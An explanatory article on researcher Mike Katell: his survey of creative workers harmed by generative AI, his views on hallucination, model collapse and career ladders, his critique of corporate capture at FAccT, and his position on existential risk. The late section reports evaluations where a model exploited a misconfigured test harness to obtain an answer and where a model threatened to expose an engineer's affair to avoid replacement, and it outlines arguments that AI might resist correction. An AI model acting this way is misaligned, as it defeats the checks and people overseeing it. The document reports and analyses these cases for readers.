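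The findings came out in June 2025 in *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025). The report lists Katell first, followed by 14 others in alphabetical order, including his Seattle collaborator P. M. Krafft, but its recommended citation names only the Institute for the Future of Work. A dedication at the end describes Katell as project lead until his death, and the same tribute appears in the project's summary, CREAATIF's *Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures*. He deserves credit for the project, though not every conclusion is necessarily his.

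Most respondents thought generative AI had made their working lives worse. Sixty-eight per cent said it had reduced their job security, 61 per cent that other people valued their work less, and 55 per cent that it had reduced their pay. Thirty-one per cent said it had made them more productive, and 26 per cent that it had given them better opportunities to learn. Nearly two thirds had never used it in their work, so many respondents were describing the effects of its use by clients and competitors.

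Translators were among the worst affected, with 86 per cent reporting less job security. One said they were "no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content". Freelancers also did worse than employees:

| Effect attributed to generative AI | Self-employed or freelance | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | 61% | 30% |
| Worse terms and conditions | 47% | 27% |
| Better job security | 5% | 16% |
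| Higher productivity | 27% | 46% |

Consent was another common complaint. Only 5 per cent of respondents knew that developers had trained AI on their work with their permission. Another 30 per cent suspected that developers had used their work, and 33 per cent did not have enough information to tell. Workshop participants repeatedly described contracts that let companies use their work or voices for AI, which they signed because they could not afford to lose the job. One performer said that actors on a superhero film were photographed without explanation, and suspected that the studio wanted the pictures to generate crowds.

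The figures cannot be generalised to all British creative workers. Three quarters of the survey respondents belonged to a union, and the team distributed the first survey mainly through the partner unions. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Some groups were small. The 86 per cent figure for translators, for example, comes from 38 people. Katell and colleagues refer to 335 freelance workers, but 62 of the survey respondents said they were employees, some of whom may also have freelanced.

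It is also hard to tell how much AI caused these problems, because the surveys recorded what people blamed on AI and the team had no earlier figures for comparison. Many participants said AI was aggravating problems they already had, such as contracts from the early 2000s that let companies reuse recorded performances. When the survey asked how AI had changed clients' approach to contracts and commissions, the most common answer was that it had changed little. So the study is good evidence that many unionized freelancers believed by 2024 that AI was costing them money, and that they had little power to refuse its use. It is weaker evidence of how much money they had lost. Generative AI has improved a great deal since then, and the balance of gains and losses may have changed too.

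Some of the CREAATIF team's recommendations follow closely from what workers said in the survey. The team called for developers to get explicit consent before using people's work, for a ban on blanket contracts that take all rights for ever, and for a public register of predatory terms. Other recommendations go well beyond the survey. Taxing AI companies to pay for a safety net for creative workers, for example, would need economic evidence that the project did not collect. The team also wanted companies to assess the effects of generative AI on jobs, in consultation with workers, before introducing it, much as the Turing proposal had recommended for public agencies.

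### Continuing the work

Queen Mary has a memorial fellowship in Katell's name. Leslie is a professor at its Digital Environment Research Institute and was still advising the Council of Europe's committee on HUDERIA in April 2026. The Turing also remained involved after Katell's death, and in June 2025 it and the Council brought companies together to test whether they could use the method in practice.

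## Katell's public views on generative AI and existential risk

In the last months of his life, Katell talked about generative AI to people who were deciding whether to use it at work. He spoke on ethics to the European Medical Writers Association on 9 May 2024, and The Publication Plan's *Meeting report* (2024) summarizes the talk. His fullest public statement is CIM Marketing Podcast's *The truth about AI* (2024), a 36-minute conversation with host Ben Walker for the Chartered Institute of Marketing. They recorded it before Britain's general election of 4 July, and the institute released it that month, weeks before he died.

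### False answers

People in the industry call it a hallucination when an AI system presents something false as fact. Walker mentioned a newspaper story that ChatGPT had told users Labour had won the coming British election, with 467 seats. Katell called the problem "potentially unsolvable" in general-purpose systems, though many people expected the next version to fix such errors. He blamed the training data. Developers use whatever they can find, including satire, fiction and book-length conspiracy theories, and he thought the software could not reliably distinguish these from fact. He made an exception for systems with a narrow task, such as medical diagnosis, which were becoming more accurate.

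He had given the medical writers a different reason. He told them that developers train these systems to produce plausible text, which makes the systems very complex versions of autocomplete. One of his examples, that ChatGPT could not solve some simple mathematical problems, is badly out of date, since AI systems now do research mathematics. His explanation has held up better. In a 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that a model would make some errors even if everything in its training data were true. For instance, no pattern in the data lets a model work out a stranger's birthday. They also pointed out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers end up rewarding guesses.

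That supports Katell's view that false output is more than an early problem that will pass. But it weakens his suggestion that nobody can solve the problem, because developers can train a model to decline questions when its confidence is low. It also suggests that cleaner data would help less than he implied.

Katell was as worried about readers as about the software. He thought people were still not very good at comparing search results and spotting unreliable ones, even after years of learning to do so, and a chatbot gives them one confidently worded answer with nothing to compare it with.

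### Training AI on its own output

Katell also told Walker that developers were running out of human-made data while AI-generated text and pictures were spreading across the internet. New models would learn from the output of older ones, including its mistakes, and become less and less reliable, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* the same month. They trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and the models first lost unusual cases and eventually produced nonsense. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had found a few months earlier that this depends on throwing away the human-made data. When they kept that data and added AI output to it, the models did not collapse.

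Developers have strong reasons to keep their older data, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since 2024. The mechanism Katell described is real, but the general decline he feared has not happened.

### The bottom of the career ladder

Katell thought generative AI in 2024 produced work of low to medium quality, the kind firms give to beginners. An intern who does a good job on an icon or some background music gets a harder task next. If firms automate those beginner tasks, he said, they "chop some of the bottom rungs out of that career ladder" and may later have nobody to promote.

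Beginners also learn by doing routine work. Katell had read about someone in commercial property who refused to use a valuation tool because he wanted his staff to learn to value property by hand before making bigger decisions. Similarly, a copywriter who has written hundreds of dull paragraphs can tell whether a chatbot's paragraph is any good.

The best-known later evidence supports Katell's first claim. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had fared better. The falls came mainly where AI tends to do a task outright rather than help a person do it. Payroll records cannot prove that AI was the cause, and they cannot yet test Katell's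 second claim, because a shortage of experienced people would take much longer to appear.

### Filtering, and asking AI about your own work

Walker asked whether technology companies were doing enough to remove bias. Katell answered that some bias comes from the data and the people who label it. He described a Google image collection in which a search for "wedding dress" brought up white gowns, while the system did not recognize an Indian bride's dress as a wedding dress.

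But companies also add bias on purpose. To stop a chatbot producing racist or sexist text, they pay people around the world piece rates to mark outputs as offensive, incorrect or inappropriate, then adjust the system to avoid such outputs. Katell called this filtering both necessary and a bias, since somebody has to decide what is acceptable. He added that the most acceptable answer may not be the most accurate or the fairest, and repeated a joke that ChatGPT sounds like a corporate trainer.

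It is a little confusing to use one word for both a system that overlooks Indian brides and a decision to block racist abuse. But Katell's underlying point is sound and close to his thesis, where he argued that an appearance of objectivity hides designers' choices. Here he was concerned that a handful of companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, make those choices for everyone else.

Katell advised using AI to improve work rather than to do it. A writer stuck on a paragraph can ask a chatbot for three other versions and choose among them. Walker summed this up as asking AI about your work rather than about the world, and Katell agreed. The advice makes sense if false output is the main danger, because the writer already knows what the paragraph is supposed to mean. It does less to prevent blandness, which Katell also feared, because a system that compares a sentence with millions of others may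 well nudge it towards the most ordinary version.

### The answer on existential risk

Walker's last question was whether people should be scared of AI. In his answer, Katell himself raised the possibility that AI would annihilate civilization. "I don't think so," he said, then added that he did not think AI would do that on its own. He thought threats to society came from the people who make technologies and from how others use them. "It's not the AI that's dangerous," he concluded. "It's the people behind AI that we should be concerned about."

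Katell's example was creative work, which he was then studying for CREAATIF. He argued that if AI threatened artists' livelihoods, it was because people had chosen which technologies to build and which jobs to aim them at.

This was a brief reply at the end of a programme about marketing, and Katell gave no argument about what more capable systems might do. But he co-authored two longer papers on the politics of the subject. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, June 2024) argued that governments were paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes, and cited the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both from 2023, as examples. Katell was fourth of the twelve authors. The paper reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms it found into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation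 and the exploitation of labour and natural resources.

The review is good evidence that researchers had documented many kinds of present harm, but it cannot show that governments neglected those harms because of concern about extinction.

The other paper, *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, has 17 authors, including Leslie and Ashurst. They observed that politicians who claimed AI had brought humanity to a turning point had settled for voluntary commitments and non-binding codes, which hardly matched such language. They asked who decides when and where companies build these systems, and who benefits.

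### Who pays for research on AI's harms?

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic meeting in Katell's field, covers the harm that algorithms do. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) had already argued that technology companies used the conference to certify their commitment to ethics, and that the companies' presence kept out people with first-hand experience of harm.

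The three authors first discussed other industries. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research that did not threaten them, such as work on heredity and cancer, and their lawyers cited it as evidence that the causes of lung disease were uncertain. Reviews of drug trials have found that company-funded studies favour the sponsor's product more often, even when the methods are rigorous, partly because companies choose what to publish.

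Their main example from FAccT was a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants by comparing their answers on a set of tasks with those of an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics paid the Northeastern University researchers who did the audit and set its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

The auditors checked the software against an American guideline called the four-fifths rule. If half the men pass a test, for example, at least 40 per cent of the women should too. The software met the standard, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited". Young and colleagues objected that the rule defines fairness narrowly, and that a product that meets it may protect employers from lawsuits more than it protects applicants.

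The auditors disclosed the funding and the limits on their work in the published paper. But FAccT did not require full funding disclosures during review in 2021, and reviewers did not see authors' names, so the reviewers may not have known about the funding. The lead auditor also sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper.

Young and colleagues also found that at least nine members of the conference's steering committee worked for technology firms, while nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. The researchers described companies as the conference's primary sponsors, although their own list for 2021 is more mixed, with six technology companies among the eleven names and charitable foundations making up most of the rest. Some participants shared their unease, and one warned in a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022)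 that companies could adopt parts of the research in ways that gave harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy".

They asked the conference for a public registry of research funding, many more places for activists, and open debate instead of an appearance of agreement. They also disclosed their own interests: British public funds paid Katell's salary, Young had recently been an intern at Microsoft Research, and they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor socially.

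The paper makes a strong case that FAccT handled conflicts of interest badly. It does not show that the Pymetrics audit reached the wrong result, and it concedes that independent researchers might have reached the same one. Access is also a practical difficulty, as Katell knew from his thesis, in which he could not check HireVue's interview software because he did not have its code. The Northeastern team got Pymetrics' source code by working with the company. If researchers refused such arrangements, many products would go unexamined unless regulators could order companies to open them up.

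Katell did not mention this paper on the podcast, but it helps explain why he answered Walker's question about fear of AI by discussing the motives of its makers.

### Can AI be dangerous through its own behaviour?

Some of the main arguments for existential risk do not depend on bad motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction. People might misuse it or have an accident with it, for instance by using it to design a lethal pathogen, or AI might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Katell's answer fits misuse well, but AI could pursue such goals even if its makers meant well.

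That argument starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. A system with a badly specified goal would have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. So it might resist when its makers tried to correct the mistake. If it were far better than people at planning and persuasion, they might not be able to stop it.

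Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They found no evidence that it had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the boom and the worry. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

Each step of the argument about goals is open to dispute, and the last assumes systems far more capable than people. But Katell's own account of AI makes the first step easier to believe. He told marketers that companies could not stop their chatbots from producing falsehoods, and that engineers were "scratching their heads" over model collapse. If developers cannot make a system meet a requirement as basic as accuracy, their good intentions are not enough to make it safe.

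Tests published since his death have strengthened this point. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024) describes a test in which a model was asked to break into a practice server that had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the system running the test and used it to start a new copy of the server that output the answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a test set in a fictional office. The model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. Both tests show that a model can act in ways its developers did not intend, a possibility that Katell's answer left out. They harmed nobody and do not show that AI could destroy civilization.

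He could have replied that people built these models and decide where to use them. That is a good argument about who should answer for any damage, but it only partly explains where danger comes from. A regulator who looked only at a company's motives could miss a system that its makers did not understand.

### The planned book

CIM's short biography, *Dr. Mike Katell*, describes him as writing a book to encourage clear thinking about technology, with the working title "AI is Going to Destroy Us and Other Myths". The title is blunter than his answer to Walker, in which he ruled out only that AI would destroy civilization by itself. No part of the book appears to have been published, and neither University of Washington Magazine nor Tech Policy Lab mentioned it when reporting his death.
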